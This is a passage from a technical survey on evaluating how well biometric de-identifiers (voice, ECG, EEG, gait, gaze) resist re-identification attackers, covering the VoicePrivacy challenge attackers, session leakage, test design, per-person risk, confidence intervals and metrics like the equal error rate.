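Adapting the attacker to a new de-identifier also takes little data and compute. With a tenth of the de-identified training speech, roughly 10,400 utterances, the staged attacker beat the best challenge entry on six of the seven systems and came within 0.2 points of it on T8-5. Arefeen and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics processor and have released the model trained on converted speech, so lack of resources is a weak reason for evaluators to skip this attack.

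### The 2026 challenge attacker

The organisers built the official attacker for the 2026 competition on this work. Miao and colleagues set out the procedure.

1. The attacker represents each recording in two ways. One is a set of features from WavLM, a large network that has learned the general structure of speech from unlabelled recordings. The other is the energy in a series of frequency bands. Separate branches process the two, and the network then merges them into one vector per recording.
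2. The organisers train this network to name the original speaker in about 9,000 hours of converted speech. The original speakers are 1,172 audiobook readers, and the voices they are converted to come from a collection of celebrity interviews.
3. Each entrant fine-tunes the network on the output of their own de-identifier and may not change the training recipe.
4. The network scores the test pairs, which now include men compared with women. An attacker does not know whether a de-identifier has kept the speaker's gender, so the organisers see no reason to spare it those comparisons. There are now 40,807 different-speaker pairs, about twice as many as before.

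Unlike the staged attacker, this one skips the stage on ordinary labelled speech, and it lets WavLM's own weights change during training.

B3 has an EER of 16.85% against this attacker. B2, a simpler baseline that uses signal processing to shift the voice's resonances, reaches 4.71%, barely above the 3.91% for untouched speech. B4 looked more private than B3 in 2024, but against the new attacker it looks less private, with an EER of 14.33%, as it does in the results of both Bakari and Arefeen.

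A second track covers French, Spanish, English and German, and its baseline results show why evaluators should question the attacker as well as the de-identifier. The baseline BM3, which re-creates speech from a transcript, has an average EER of 40.54%, but its EER is 22.69% in English and between 45% and 48% in each of the other three languages. BM3 may hide French speakers twice as well as English ones, but it seems at least as likely that the attacker is weaker outside English, since the 9,000 hours of converted speech come from readers of English audiobooks. Another baseline, BM1, has an average EER of 2.37%, which is lower than the 5.54% for the original speech. De-identification cannot make people easier to recognise, at least for an attacker who holds the originals and the software, so the attacker tested on the original speech was presumably not as well trained as the one tested on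 BM1.

EERs from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable. *LiveAnon* (2026), which evaluates a new de-identifier under both protocols, reports the two sets of numbers separately because the 2026 attacker is stronger. The organisers also changed the scoring, from averaging separate EERs for women and men in 2024 to computing a single EER over all pairs in 2026. A de-identifier with a 2026 EER of 25% may well protect better than one with a 2024 EER of 35%, and the only way to find out is to run the older one against the newer attacker.

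The change of pairs probably matters little, since Arefeen and colleagues used the 2024 pairs and their closely related attacker still got slightly lower EERs on B3, B4 and B5 than the official 2026 attacker.

### Cues that ordinary recognisers miss

A recogniser trained on ordinary speech relies heavily on timbre, the tone colour that comes largely from the shape of the vocal tract. Voice de-identifiers replace timbre but usually leave rhythm, intonation and accent more or less intact, and they have to keep the words.

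To build attackers that rely on cues other than timbre, Bakari and colleagues converted more than a million utterances, each into one of 99 other voices, with a tool that keeps the original timing exactly. They then trained a recogniser to identify the original speaker. Timbre is little help with this task, so the recogniser has to use other cues. On untouched speech, their WavLM version had an EER of 7.8%, against 0.4% for the same network trained on normal recordings. So a voice carries a good deal of identity besides timbre, although Bakari and colleagues grant that the conversion may have left some timbre behind.

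The extra cues helped most when the attacker had not trained on the de-identifier's output. Against B4, the ordinary WavLM recogniser had an EER of 44.5%, and the one that had learned to do without timbre had 32.0%. After both had trained on B4's output, they were about equal, at 14.5% and 14.8%. Retraining apparently teaches a large network to find these cues by itself, but a smaller network may not manage it. Bakari and colleagues found that the official 2024 attacker did not finish learning under the official recipe. With a lower learning rate, twice as many passes through the data and some pretraining, the same kind of network reduced the EER on B5 from 34.3% to 31.6%, while WavLM reduced it to 22.5%.

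T10-2 is the odd case because retraining on its output made several attackers worse. The WavLM attacker that ignores timbre had an EER of 22.1% before retraining and 29.2% after. A version trained on converted audiobooks, but never on T10-2's output, reached 14.4%. It did just as well with untouched reference recordings, which makes it an ignorant attacker by the usual classification, but it did far better than the semi-informed attacker that had put T10-2 in the top privacy category.

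Bakari and colleagues suggest that T10-2 is especially good at hiding rhythm and accent, but their own 14.4% is hard to reconcile with that. A fault in the training data is the more likely explanation. The team that won on T8-5 could not apply its method to T10-2 because the paired recordings for that system did not match in distribution. Tomashenko and colleagues also list T10-2 among the entries that did not comply with the 2024 rules. If the training speech differed systematically from the test speech, attackers that fit the training speech closely would have learned patterns that did not apply to the test speech.

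Other attackers concentrate on a single kind of cue. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* uses sound durations, and *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) is about accent. *VoxATtack* (2025) uses the words as well as the audio, on the theory that people have habits of phrasing. In the comparison by Arefeen and colleagues, VoxATtack beat the challenge winners on T25-1, with 24.5% against 27.77%, and lost to them on T12-5. No de-identifier that preserves the words can remove this cue. However, the test speakers are reading audiobooks, so their words may reflect the book more than the reader, and a text-based attacker could do better or worse on conversation.

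### Undoing the de-identification

All of these attackers rely on a network to find the leak by learning from examples. An attacker who understands the de-identifier can sometimes find the leak directly. *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization* (Bauer, Bao and colleagues, 2025) does this without training any model.

The attack targets a VoicePrivacy baseline that represents the speaker's voice as a vector x. The de-identifier finds the 200 vectors in a public pool that are nearest to x, or the 200 that are farthest from it, picks 100 of these at random, and averages them into a new vector p. It then synthesises the speech with p in place of x. The new voice sounds like no particular person, but p still depends on x. Two recordings of one person lead to nearly the same 200 candidates, so their averages tend to be close.

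An ideal attacker with two suspects, whose vectors are x₁ and x₂, would compute

Pr(Transf(x₁) = p) / Pr(Transf(x₂) = p),

where Transf is the random replacement step, and accuse the first suspect if the ratio is above 1. These probabilities are awkward to calculate, so Bauer and colleagues approximate the comparison. They run each suspect's original speech through the de-identifier, extract the vector from the result, and pick the suspect whose vector lies nearest to that of the target. They report that this beats the trained recognisers.

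The conditions favour the attacker, because there are at most 29 suspects and the target's utterances all share one replacement vector, which the current VoicePrivacy rules forbid. The organisers have also since dropped this baseline. The attack would lose the main thing it exploits if the de-identifier chose the new voice independently of the old one. But an evaluator could run it in an afternoon, and it tests something that a large network might take a long time to discover.

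A more general approach is to learn to reverse the de-identification. An attacker with the software can produce matched pairs of original and altered recordings, train a network to turn the altered version into the original, apply it to the released data, and run an ordinary recogniser on the output. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) did this with face images in *Fantômas*. The same idea works on voice vectors. *On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* looks for the geometric transformation that best aligns the vectors from before and after de-identification.

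Purification requires less of the attacker, who only removes what the de-identifier added, or evens out the artificial voices, before comparing recordings. One team in the Attacker Challenge did something similar, normalising the speech by passing it through a voice converter again. Failure to purify the signal is weak evidence of protection. The ECG de-identifier of Ki and colleagues withstood every filter tested but failed against a retrained attacker.

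### Detecting an attacker that has learned the wrong thing

The largest overestimate of privacy in the speech literature came from an evaluation that followed the semi-informed protocol. Panariello and colleagues re-examined a published system, which they call C1, and measured an EER of 41%. C1 calculates the new voice from the old one with a fixed function, so all recordings of one person end up with nearly the same artificial voice, even though C1 processes each separately. The attacker trains its own copy of the function, which assigns artificial voices to speakers differently. Its recogniser therefore learns the artificial voices and fails, as already described for one voice per speaker.

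Panariello and colleagues changed only the voices in the training data, giving each utterance a randomly chosen one. When they retrained the recogniser, the EER dropped to 10%. They confirmed the explanation with a version of B3 that gives each speaker one fixed voice. A recogniser trained on this version's output had an EER of 44.78%, while one trained on ordinary B3 output, with a new voice each time, had 27.31% on the same test speech. An attacker therefore does better with training data that departs from the de-identifier's own way of assigning voices.

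Differences in software can have a similar effect. When Panariello and colleagues replaced the part of B5 that extracts the words and trained the attacker on output from the modified version, the EER on B5 rose from 34.34% to 43.71%. Replacing the last stage of B3, which generates the sound, made little difference. An attacker who works from a published description may look much weaker than one who has the actual software.

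They also propose a test for such faults. The evaluator sets aside a tenth of the attacker's training recordings and measures the EER on them, using five recordings per person as references. This EER will be lower than the one on the test set, because the attacker has trained on these people, so the evaluator checks how much lower it is. For B3 with a properly matched attacker, the EER was 11% on the set-aside recordings and 27% on the test set. When the attacker had trained on B3 and was tested on B4, the figures were 10% and 44%. Panariello and colleagues plotted both EERs for several matched cases, drew a line through them, and found that nearly all the faulty evaluations fell below it, with cases like C1 farthest away.

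The test can detect an attacker that has specialised in the wrong thing, but not one that is simply weak. Panariello and colleagues fit their line to the matched baselines, which they treat as examples of sound evaluation. These include B3, B4 and B5 under the 2024 attacker, but later attackers cut the EERs on all three by around 40% or more.

Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, found another symptom of a weak attacker. They tested a de-identifier in two versions, one that picks any replacement voice and one that picks only voices of the speaker's own gender. The second reveals the speaker's gender, so it should be easier to attack. But the official 2024 attacker did little better than chance against it, with an EER near 50%. A network with twice as many channels lowered the EER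 to 22.4% in one configuration and 17.0% in another. When a de-identifier that plainly reveals more gets a better privacy score, the attacker is too weak.

To see what their recogniser had learned, they attached a second classifier to its output and trained it to identify the artificial voice. In one configuration, this classifier was wrong only 4% of the time, while the classifier for the real speaker was wrong 90% of the time, so the recogniser was mostly encoding the artificial voice. They then trained the network to make the artificial voice unrecognisable from its output. This reduced the EER from 17.4% to 13.9% for a de-identifier of the same type as B5 with replacement voices of the same gender, but made no difference when the voices were chosen freely.

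### When to stop

None of these studies gives a rule for when an evaluator has searched enough, but together their checks make a workable one. Almost all the evidence comes from speech, and equivalent checks for other kinds of recordings are mostly untested.

1. Check the attacker on original data. It should come close to the best published result there. If it recognises people better after de-identification, the clear level is wrong.
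2. Train it on output from the exact software under test, and give each training recording a new random artificial identity, even if the de-identifier would not.
3. Compare its error on held-out recordings of the training people with its error on the test people, and look for an unusually large gap. Where possible, also check whether its output still reveals the artificial identity.
4. Increase the amount of de-identified training data in steps. Between a tenth and all of the data, the EER of Arefeen and colleagues' attacker on T25-1 fell from 23.88% to 20.81%, so more data might have lowered it further. On B4 it moved only from 13.93% to 13.81%.
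5. Try attackers that differ in kind. A useful set has a large pretrained model, one that has practised on the output of other de-identifiers, one that cannot use the most obvious cue, and one that exploits the de-identifier's mechanism. For skeletons, the second could practise on motion that several retargeting tools have transferred to other bodies, and the third could work from skeletons with standardised limb lengths.
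6. Choose between attackers on development data, and repeat the training with different random seeds. Franzreb and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 1.2 points over three runs, so an improvement of half a point may be nothing.
7. Stop when several attackers of different kinds, each of which passes the first three checks, fail to lower the error by more than this variation. Report the best result as an upper limit on protection, together with its date and a list of everything that was tried.

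The evaluator should also release de-identified training data so that others can keep searching for stronger attackers. The VoicePrivacy organisers require every entrant to do this, which gave the Attacker Challenge seven systems to attack. For 2026 they are also collecting de-identified Mandarin and Japanese speech for a future round.

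## Choosing the people and recordings for the test

An attacker's accuracy depends partly on the test data. An evaluation needs recordings for several purposes, and if it uses the same recording for two of them, the attacker may succeed because of the overlap rather than because the signal identifies anyone.

### Separate people and separate recordings

A full evaluation uses one group of people to train the de-identifier, a second to train the attacker's general model of how people tend to differ, and a third for the test. Each person in the test group needs two sets of recordings, one for the attacker's references and one for the tests.

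The de-identifier needs to be trained on people who are not in the test. Many de-identifiers are trained to fool an identity classifier, and they may hide the people in their training data better than they hide new people. MIRAGE was trained on recordings of the same 40 people who appear in its test, and the EEG autoencoder of Fuhrmeister and colleagues was trained on its 35 test subjects. In the clinic example, the retrained attacker's 43.4% therefore applies to patients whose data helped to train MIRAGE. New patients could well be easier to identify.

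Whether the attacker may train on recordings of its targets, the people it will try to identify, depends on what the test is meant to measure. Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cardiac Features*, criticise ECG studies that report 99% accuracy or more after training on each patient's first session, because the network was tested on patients it had already seen. That is a flaw in a study of a login system, which has to work for new users. In a closed-set privacy test, training on the targets is normal, since the attacker holds labelled reference recordings of them and would certainly use these for training. The attacker must not train on the test recordings or on anything the device captured alongside them.

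The evaluator also needs separate data for choosing the de-identifier's settings. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used EEG from people who imagined moving their hands or feet. Their de-identifier measures how the signals at different electrodes vary together in each person, and pulls these patterns towards the group's. They chose its four strength settings on each person's first session and tested once on the second. The best of their five main attackers identified the person in 15.6% of trials, among nine people. They then ran 256 combinations of settings on the second session, and the lowest identification rate among those with similar task accuracy was 15.2%. Choosing the settings without seeing the test data had therefore raised the rate by only 0.4 percentage points. On a larger dataset of 54 people, another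 setting lowered the attacker's accuracy from 9.9% to 6.7%, but they did not adopt it because they had found it on the test session.

### Recognising the session instead of the person

A recording contains traces of the session as well as the person. Electrodes may sit a centimetre higher one day than the next, a headset may slip, or a lamp may hum in one bedroom but not another. If the reference and test recordings come from the same session, the attacker can match them using these traces.

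Thiebaud and colleagues measured the effect on ECGs from exercise tests at a Marseille hospital. Of 1,651 patients, 128 came back for another exercise test a median of 346 days later, and the researchers kept 64 of these patients for testing. They compared two ways of using eight ECG leads, each recording the heart from a different angle.

| Recogniser | EER, same session | EER, different sessions |
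|---|---|---|
| One network sees all eight leads together | 1.7% | 16.4% |
| One network per lead, scores averaged | 1.0% | 5.6% |

Within a session the two recognisers perform almost equally well, but across sessions one makes about three times as many errors as the other. Thiebaud and colleagues suspect that a network that processes all the leads together learns the electrodes' relative positions. Changes in the heart mattered less than the change of session. For the better recogniser, comparing a heartbeat at peak effort with one at rest gave an EER of 1.7% within a session and 7.8% across sessions. Comparing two peak-effort heartbeats from different sessions gave a similar EER of 8.1%.

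The gap can be even larger for EEG. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) describes same-session testing as standard practice in EEG recognition, although researchers know that it overstates accuracy. When its tests compared references from a person's first session with recordings from later ones, the EER on two datasets was 31% to 35% with a simple distance-based matcher and 46% to 50%, close to guessing, with a statistical classifier.

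Muhaimin and Nagarajan also tested across sessions, and before de-identification their best attacker named the right person from a single trial 90.8% of the time, both among nine people and among 54. The two studies use different attackers and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But a recogniser that fails across sessions may simply be weak, so its failure doesn't show that EEG hardly identifies people from one day to the next. The search for a stronger attacker has to cover cross-session tests too. Muhaimin and Nagarajan's 15.6% also depended on the choice of attacker. It came from attackers that used the electrode patterns the de-identifier was built to alter, while a neural network that used the EEG signal directly still identified 83.3% of the de-identified trials, down from 94.4%.

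Neighbouring samples are a more basic problem, because signals recorded a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. When Lange and colleagues cut their attack slices from the smartwatch recordings, they threw away about 16 seconds of adjoining signal so that a slice could not match its own edges. They also cut the same amount from everyone else's recordings, because their distance measure favours short recordings and the target's would otherwise have been the shortest. These precautions deal with neighbouring samples, but each slice still comes from the same session as the rest of the target's recording.

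NTU RGB+D 60, the dataset behind the clinic example, has a less obvious overlap between training and test data. Three cameras filmed each performance at the same time, and the usual cross-view split trains on two cameras and tests on the third. The attacker's training data therefore includes nearly every test performance, filmed from another angle. This overlap may account for some of the retrained attacker's 43.4%.

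Task models can take the same shortcut. In *EEG-Based Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using Two-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), a random split put segments of the same person's recording into both training and test data. The classifier learned to recognise individuals instead of the trait, which inflated its accuracy. On people the classifier had never seen, the ranking of brain regions by usefulness reversed. A de-identification method that removes identity also removes this shortcut, so with a random split, task accuracy would drop and the method would appear to have damaged the data even if the task signal were intact.

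A good design takes the reference recordings from each person's first session and the test recordings from later ones. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) does this for EEG with 100 test subjects and 1,699 sessions. Only 182 of the later sessions fall between the fourth month and the end of the first year, 89 in the second year and 71 in the third, so an error rate pooled over all of them mostly reflects short gaps between recordings. Reporting a separate error rate for each range of gaps avoids this problem.

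Many datasets do not allow a test across recording sessions. Hanisch and colleagues split each person's walking sequences at random, so their gait results do not show how well an attacker would identify the same people on another day. *From ECG Signals to Representative-Morphology Heatmaps for Biometric Recognition* (2026) also does not require separate sessions and lists performance across sessions and devices as an open question.

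### The lensless-gaze audit

Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, show how much the choice of frames can matter. They studied eye tracking with a lensless camera, which has a patterned mask instead of a lens. People often describe such cameras as privacy-friendly because the images mean nothing to a human viewer. Vimalkanth and Mitra simulated the camera on an existing set of eye images and tested how well an attacker could identify people at each stage between the sensor and the final output.

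The researchers trained the gaze-estimation model on 288 people, validated it on 36 more, and kept another 36 for the identification attack. They split each of these 36 people's 100 ordered frames into four consecutive blocks of 25. The attacker trained on three blocks and tried to identify the people in the fourth. It was right 97.7% of the time on ordinary eye images and 96.7% on lensless ones, compared with 2.8% by chance. The lensless images, though unreadable, therefore gave almost no protection against identification.

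The model then compresses each image into a list of 192 numbers, the embedding, and uses it to estimate a gaze direction. An app could release that direction in full, or only a token identifying which of 128 regions the person is looking at. The residual is the difference between the full direction and the token, which a device might keep for its own use.

| What the attacker sees | Main test, one frame | Tiled test, one frame | Tiled test, 25 frames |
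|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 94.3% | – | – |
| Full gaze direction | 72.6% | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| Residual | 62.1% | 44.9% | 36.8% |
| Token | 38.1% | 34.0% | 39.9% |

The tiled test measures what an attacker gains from seeing several frames. Vimalkanth and Mitra grouped consecutive frames into tiles that do not overlap, then trained the attacker on the earliest tiles and tested it on the latest, so no frame was used for both training and testing. Even with one frame per tile, accuracy on the full gaze direction was 17 points lower than in the main test, although only the choice of training and test frames had changed.

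Longer tiles helped the attacker when it counted tokens into a histogram, and hurt it when it averaged the other two outputs. Vimalkanth and Mitra explain that averaging can suppress cues in individual frames. It may also matter that 100 frames make only four tiles of 25, which leaves the attacker very few examples of each person to learn from.

On the lensless images, identification accuracy was 99.7% when the researchers assigned frames at random, 96.7% with consecutive blocks, and 91.5% with the widest possible gap between training and test frames. All three tests used only one sequence per person. Six numbers describing only the eye crop's position and the image's brightness were enough to identify people 95.5% of the time, and these numbers depend heavily on the lighting and on how the headset sat. The token has a similar weakness. The median person's gaze fell into only two regions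 during the whole recording, so the attacker may have learned where each person happened to be looking that day.

For these reasons, Vimalkanth and Mitra do not claim that the attack would work after someone takes the headset off and puts it back on. They could not test this because the dataset has no session labels. They argue that the leak is still real, because a cue that identifies someone and leaves the device is useful to an attacker whether or not it comes from the body. This seems right for an attacker whose references come from the same session, such as a service that receives both the eye images and the gaze output. The audit gives no estimate for an attacker with references from last year. An evaluator should therefore report same-session and cross-session results separately where the data allow it, and say which attacker each result describes.

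### Choosing people who are easy to tell apart

Most evaluators take their test people from datasets that researchers built for recognition. Hanisch and colleagues argue that this makes the privacy test too easy. Recognition benchmarks are meant to be difficult for the recogniser, so they contain many people, some of whom look alike, and many poor images. These difficulties make a de-identifier look more effective than it is. For example, when an attacker confuses two people who already looked alike, the evaluator attributes the error to the de-identifier.

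They recommend small groups of people who are easy to tell apart. Small groups are also realistic, because an attacker can often narrow the list of candidates with other information. They compared five ways of choosing the group, using the de-identified data and an attacker trained on it.

| Strategy | People it selects | Result for faces | Result for gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random draws | Baseline | No other strategy beat the best draw |
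| Classification | Those the recogniser identifies most accurately | One of the two strongest | Consistently close to the best random draw |
| Center | Those whose average features lie farthest from the people already chosen | One of the two strongest | Varied with group size |
| Distinctive | Those whose recordings resemble one another and nobody else's | Beat the best random draw | Varied with group size |
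| Metadata | Those who differ most in traits such as age and sex | Beat the best random draw only in groups of more than about 60 | Weakest |

For groups of 15 to 500 faces, Classification and Center raised the attacker's accuracy by more than 10% over the best random draw. Hanisch and colleagues think selection did little for gait because there were only 57 people to choose from, compared with 1,000 for faces. Even in the selected gait groups, the heaviest noise they tested kept the attacker's accuracy close to chance, so a good de-identifier can pass this kind of test. Smaller groups also make a correct guess more likely, but for most de-identifiers the attacker's accuracy rose by more than that alone would explain.

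The Classification strategy selects the people whom the attacker identified best. If the evaluator then reports accuracy on the same recordings, some of the apparent vulnerability is luck, so it is safer to select people on one set of recordings and measure on another. The strategy also produces a deliberately difficult group, so its result can supplement the result for everyone but not replace it. For very small groups, Hanisch and colleagues also advise running several random draws, because a random draw can by chance be harder to protect than any selected group.

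### Unequal risk between people

An average accuracy of 10% among 40 people could mean that the attacker identifies each person one time in ten. It could also mean that the attacker never identifies 36 of them but always identifies the other four, who get no protection from the de-identifier.

The results for MIRAGE are closer to the unequal case. Carr and colleagues computed each person's identification rate under 12 frozen attackers. The median person's rate ranged from 0.0% to 2.2% across the attackers, and the most exposed person's ranged from 16.0% to 43.9%. The same two people were the most exposed under seven of the 12 attackers, so the risk seems to depend partly on the person. An attacker with the software and some labelled recordings could work out in advance who these people are.

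High individual rates can also come from a broken attacker. A frozen model given unfamiliar data may assign almost every recording to the same person. If it labels every recording "Anna", Anna's rate is 100% and everyone else's is zero, even though the model can't tell people apart. Something like this may have happened in the EEG study by Muhaimin and Nagarajan. When the attacker pooled de-identified trials, three of the four pooling rules scored exactly 11.1%, or one person in nine, in all 20 random draws. An attacker that always names the same person would get the same score.

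The evaluator can check for this by measuring both how often the attacker finds a given person and how often it is right when it names that person. Fuhrmeister and colleagues combine the two in an F1 score for each person. The people their EEG de-identifier left most exposed were mostly among the older participants, but they had no obvious physical trait in common, and the list changed with the sleep-staging model used in training. The researchers suggest leaving such people out of a release. Since the list depends on the de-identifier, a data holder would have to draw it up for the final version of the de-identifier and then test the remaining people again.

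The worst individual rate also depends on the number of recordings per person. If the true rate is 10% for all 40 people and each has 20 test recordings, there is about an 83% chance that at least one person will appear to have a rate of 25% or more. The attacker that produced MIRAGE's 43.9% had about 390 test recordings per person on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain that rate. When each person has few recordings, it is better to report the whole distribution than only the maximum.

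### How much of a result is chance

Carr and colleagues tested 18,932 recordings but only 40 people. If the recordings were independent, the 95% margin of error on the retrained attacker's 43.4% would be about 0.7 points. They are not independent, because one easily recognised person contributes hundreds of successes. Suppose that accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin is then

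1.96 × 20 / √40 ≈ 6 points,

almost nine times as wide.

Evaluators usually solve this with a bootstrap that resamples people instead of recordings. The evaluator draws at random 40 times from the 40 people, allowing repeats, keeps all the recordings of each person drawn, and computes the average accuracy again. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In verification, one person's recordings appear in many pairs, so the evaluator should draw the people first and then form the pairs.

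To compare two methods, the evaluator should test both on the same people and resample the per-person differences. Muhaimin and Nagarajan did this to compare original and de-identified data. With nine people, one task model lost 3.1 points of accuracy, with an interval of 0.1 to 7.9. With 54 people, the same kind of model lost 2.2 points, with a narrower interval of 0.9 to 3.7. A rank test on the individual changes gave p = 0.16 for the nine people and p = 0.006 for the 54, so the smaller loss is better established. Five people are too few for this test to settle the question, because its lowest possible two-sided p-value is then 0.0625, even if all five change in the same direction.

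Results also vary with the random seed used in training. Carr and colleagues trained MIRAGE from five seeds, and the frozen task model's accuracy ranged from 29.7% to 42.0% across the five copies. They also ran five seeds of a competing retargeting method. The frozen attacker identified 22.1% of that method's recordings on average, but 16.7% for the best seed, so comparing one method's best seed with another's average would be unfair. Using all five seeds of each, they found that MIRAGE lowered frozen identification by 11.7 points more than the competitor, with an interval from 7.8 to 15.7. They compared the methods on four measures, and all four differences stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

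All ten of those training runs used the same 40 people, so the test supports the claim that MIRAGE would beat its competitor again on these people, but not on another group. An interval reflects only the factors the evaluator varied. In the gaze audit, the interval for the full gaze direction, 69.4% to 76.2%, reflects variation across five restarts of the attacker's training. Choosing different frames lowered the result to 55.7%, far below that interval.

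A difference between two de-identifiers should be larger than the variation between random seeds, and its confidence interval over people should exclude zero. Both de-identifiers must also be tested against equally strong attackers. A difference that passes these checks may still be too small to matter to a data holder.

Results near chance need the opposite caution, because a small test can easily miss a leak. In the EEG study, identifying one person out of nine is exactly chance. But if the nine outcomes are independent, the 95% interval for the attacker's true success rate runs from almost zero to 48%. If the attacker identifies one person out of 54, the upper end is about 10%. An evaluator who claims that an attacker is no better than guessing should report the upper end of the interval.

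## Accuracy, rank and error rate, and how they change with the number of people

Some of the results so far are identification accuracies and others are equal error rates, and no general formula converts one into the other. Both are calculated from a table of similarity scores. In the invented example below, an attacker has one reference recording and one de-identified test recording from each of five people, and each cell holds the similarity between a test recording and a reference.

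| Test recording of | Anna | Ben | Carla | David | Eva | Rank of the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Carla | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1 |
| David | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Eva | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 4 |

### Measures that use the ranking

In identification, the attacker ranks the candidates in each row of the table by score. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of test recordings for which the right person comes first. Here that happens for Anna and Carla, so rank-1 accuracy is 40%, compared with 20% for guessing.

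Rank-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the right person is among the top k candidates. Here it is 60% for k = 2, 80% for k = 3 and 100% for k = 4, while random guessing would give k/5. The 97% that Moon and colleagues reported for the top five is a rank-5 accuracy. A shortlist is useful to an attacker who can narrow it down by other means, such as knowing who visited the clinic that day.

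Mean average precision takes the whole ranking into account. For one test recording, the evaluator goes down the ranked list, notes at each correct reference what share of the entries so far are correct, and averages these shares. If a person has two references and they come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. With one reference per person, average precision is simply 1 divided by the rank, so the mean for the table is

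(1 + 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 5 ≈ 0.62.

This mean average precision looks better than it is, because a random ordering of five candidates would score 0.46 on average. A random ordering of 40 would score about 0.11, more than four times the rank-1 chance level of 2.5%. Mean average precision should therefore be reported with its own chance level.

### Measures that use a threshold

In verification, the attacker compares one pair of recordings at a time and accepts the pair as a match if its score reaches a threshold. The table contains five mated scores, which compare recordings of the same person, and 20 non-mated scores, which compare recordings of different people. The true-match rate is the share of mated pairs the attacker accepts, and the miss rate is the share it rejects. The false-match rate is the share of non-mated pairs it accepts.

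| Threshold | True-match rate | Miss rate | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 0.62 | 40% | 60% | 15% |
| 0.58 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.47 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-match rate against the false-match rate at every threshold. For an attacker who guesses, the two rates are always equal, so the curve is a diagonal line. A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the miss rate against the false-match rate, usually on axes that stretch out the small values. On either curve, the EER is the error rate at the point where the miss rate equals the false-match rate, as in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026). In the table, these rates are equal at a threshold of 0.58, so the EER is 20%. In small tests the two rates move in jumps and may never be exactly equal, so evaluation software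 usually interpolates.

The true-match rate at a low false-match rate measures how well an attacker does when they want to be nearly certain before naming anyone. At a false-match rate of 5%, the attacker in the invented example finds only Anna, so the true-match rate is 20%. Measuring this accurately takes many non-mated pairs. Even with the 20,653 in the VoicePrivacy test of Tomashenko and colleagues, a false-match rate of 0.1% depends on about 21 pairs, which could involve just a few similar voices.

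Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) point out in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* that a threshold chosen to give a 1% false-match rate on one dataset may give a different rate on another. An evaluator who picks the threshold on the test scores gives the attacker information it would not have. It is safer to choose the threshold on development data and report both error rates on the test data.

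### Results below chance

If a two-way classifier is usually wrong, like the sex classifier in the ECG study, an attacker can reverse its answers, so 20% accuracy indicates as much leakage as 80% accuracy. Ki and colleagues therefore advise judging a two-way result by its distance from 50%. The attacker has to find out that the classifier is usually wrong, but this takes very little data. On ten labelled de-identified recordings, a classifier with 20% accuracy has about a 97% chance of getting most of them wrong.

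Overall accuracy can hide a leak of this kind when the groups differ in size. On the larger set of 20,000 windows, the same classifier identified sex correctly 48.8% of the time, which looks like guessing. But it would also score 48.8% if 80% of the windows came from men and it was right for 60% of the men's windows and 4% of the women's. An attacker who reversed its answers would then be right for 40% of the men's windows and 96% of the women's, an average of 68% across the two groups. Reporting accuracy separately for each group avoids the problem.

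When there are more than two possible answers, an attacker can't simply reverse the classifier's answer. Ki and colleagues' age classifier chose the right one of five age groups 8.2% of the time on the larger set, where guessing gives 20%. An attacker who ruled out the classifier's answer and guessed among the other four would be right about 23% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The attacker would gain much more if the mistakes were consistent, for instance if the classifier nearly always placed people in their seventies in the thirties group. To check for this, an evaluator can use half of the labelled de-identified recordings to find which true group each answer usually goes with, then use those matches to correct the answers on the other half and measure the accuracy. Retraining the attacker does the same thing more thoroughly.

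Results from small tests can also fall below chance by luck. An attacker who guesses at random, once for each of nine people, gets all nine wrong about 35% of the time.

Error rates can also be worse than chance. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports an EER of 47% to 58% for one of the first challenge baselines when the attacker compared de-identified speech with original references. At 58%, recordings of the same speaker look slightly less alike than recordings of different speakers, and an attacker who reversed the scores would have an EER of 42%. The organisers read these figures as a sign of full anonymisation against that attacker. When the references were also de-identified, the EER was 26% to 37%.

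### The case against the equal error rate

The organisers of the first VoicePrivacy Challenge also concluded from the EERs of 26% to 37% that an attacker would re-identify people almost half of the time. This does not follow, because an EER describes yes-or-no decisions about pairs, while the share of people an attacker can re-identify depends on how many candidates there are. The organisers introduced the measure to this field, so if they misread it, data holders are likely to misread it too.

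The equal error rate comes from systems that check identity at login, where false matches and missed matches both matter. Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, argue that it therefore does not measure how confident an attacker can be about a particular person. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, add that a real attacker may accept many false matches to miss fewer people. An attacker who is very cautious about false matches, or very tolerant of them, does not operate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal.

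How much this matters depends on how the identity information is spread across people. For example, two invented attackers could both have an EER of 30%. The even attacker has a little information about everyone, and its mated and non-mated scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres about one standard deviation apart. The patchy attacker recognises 57% of people with certainty and has no information about the rest.

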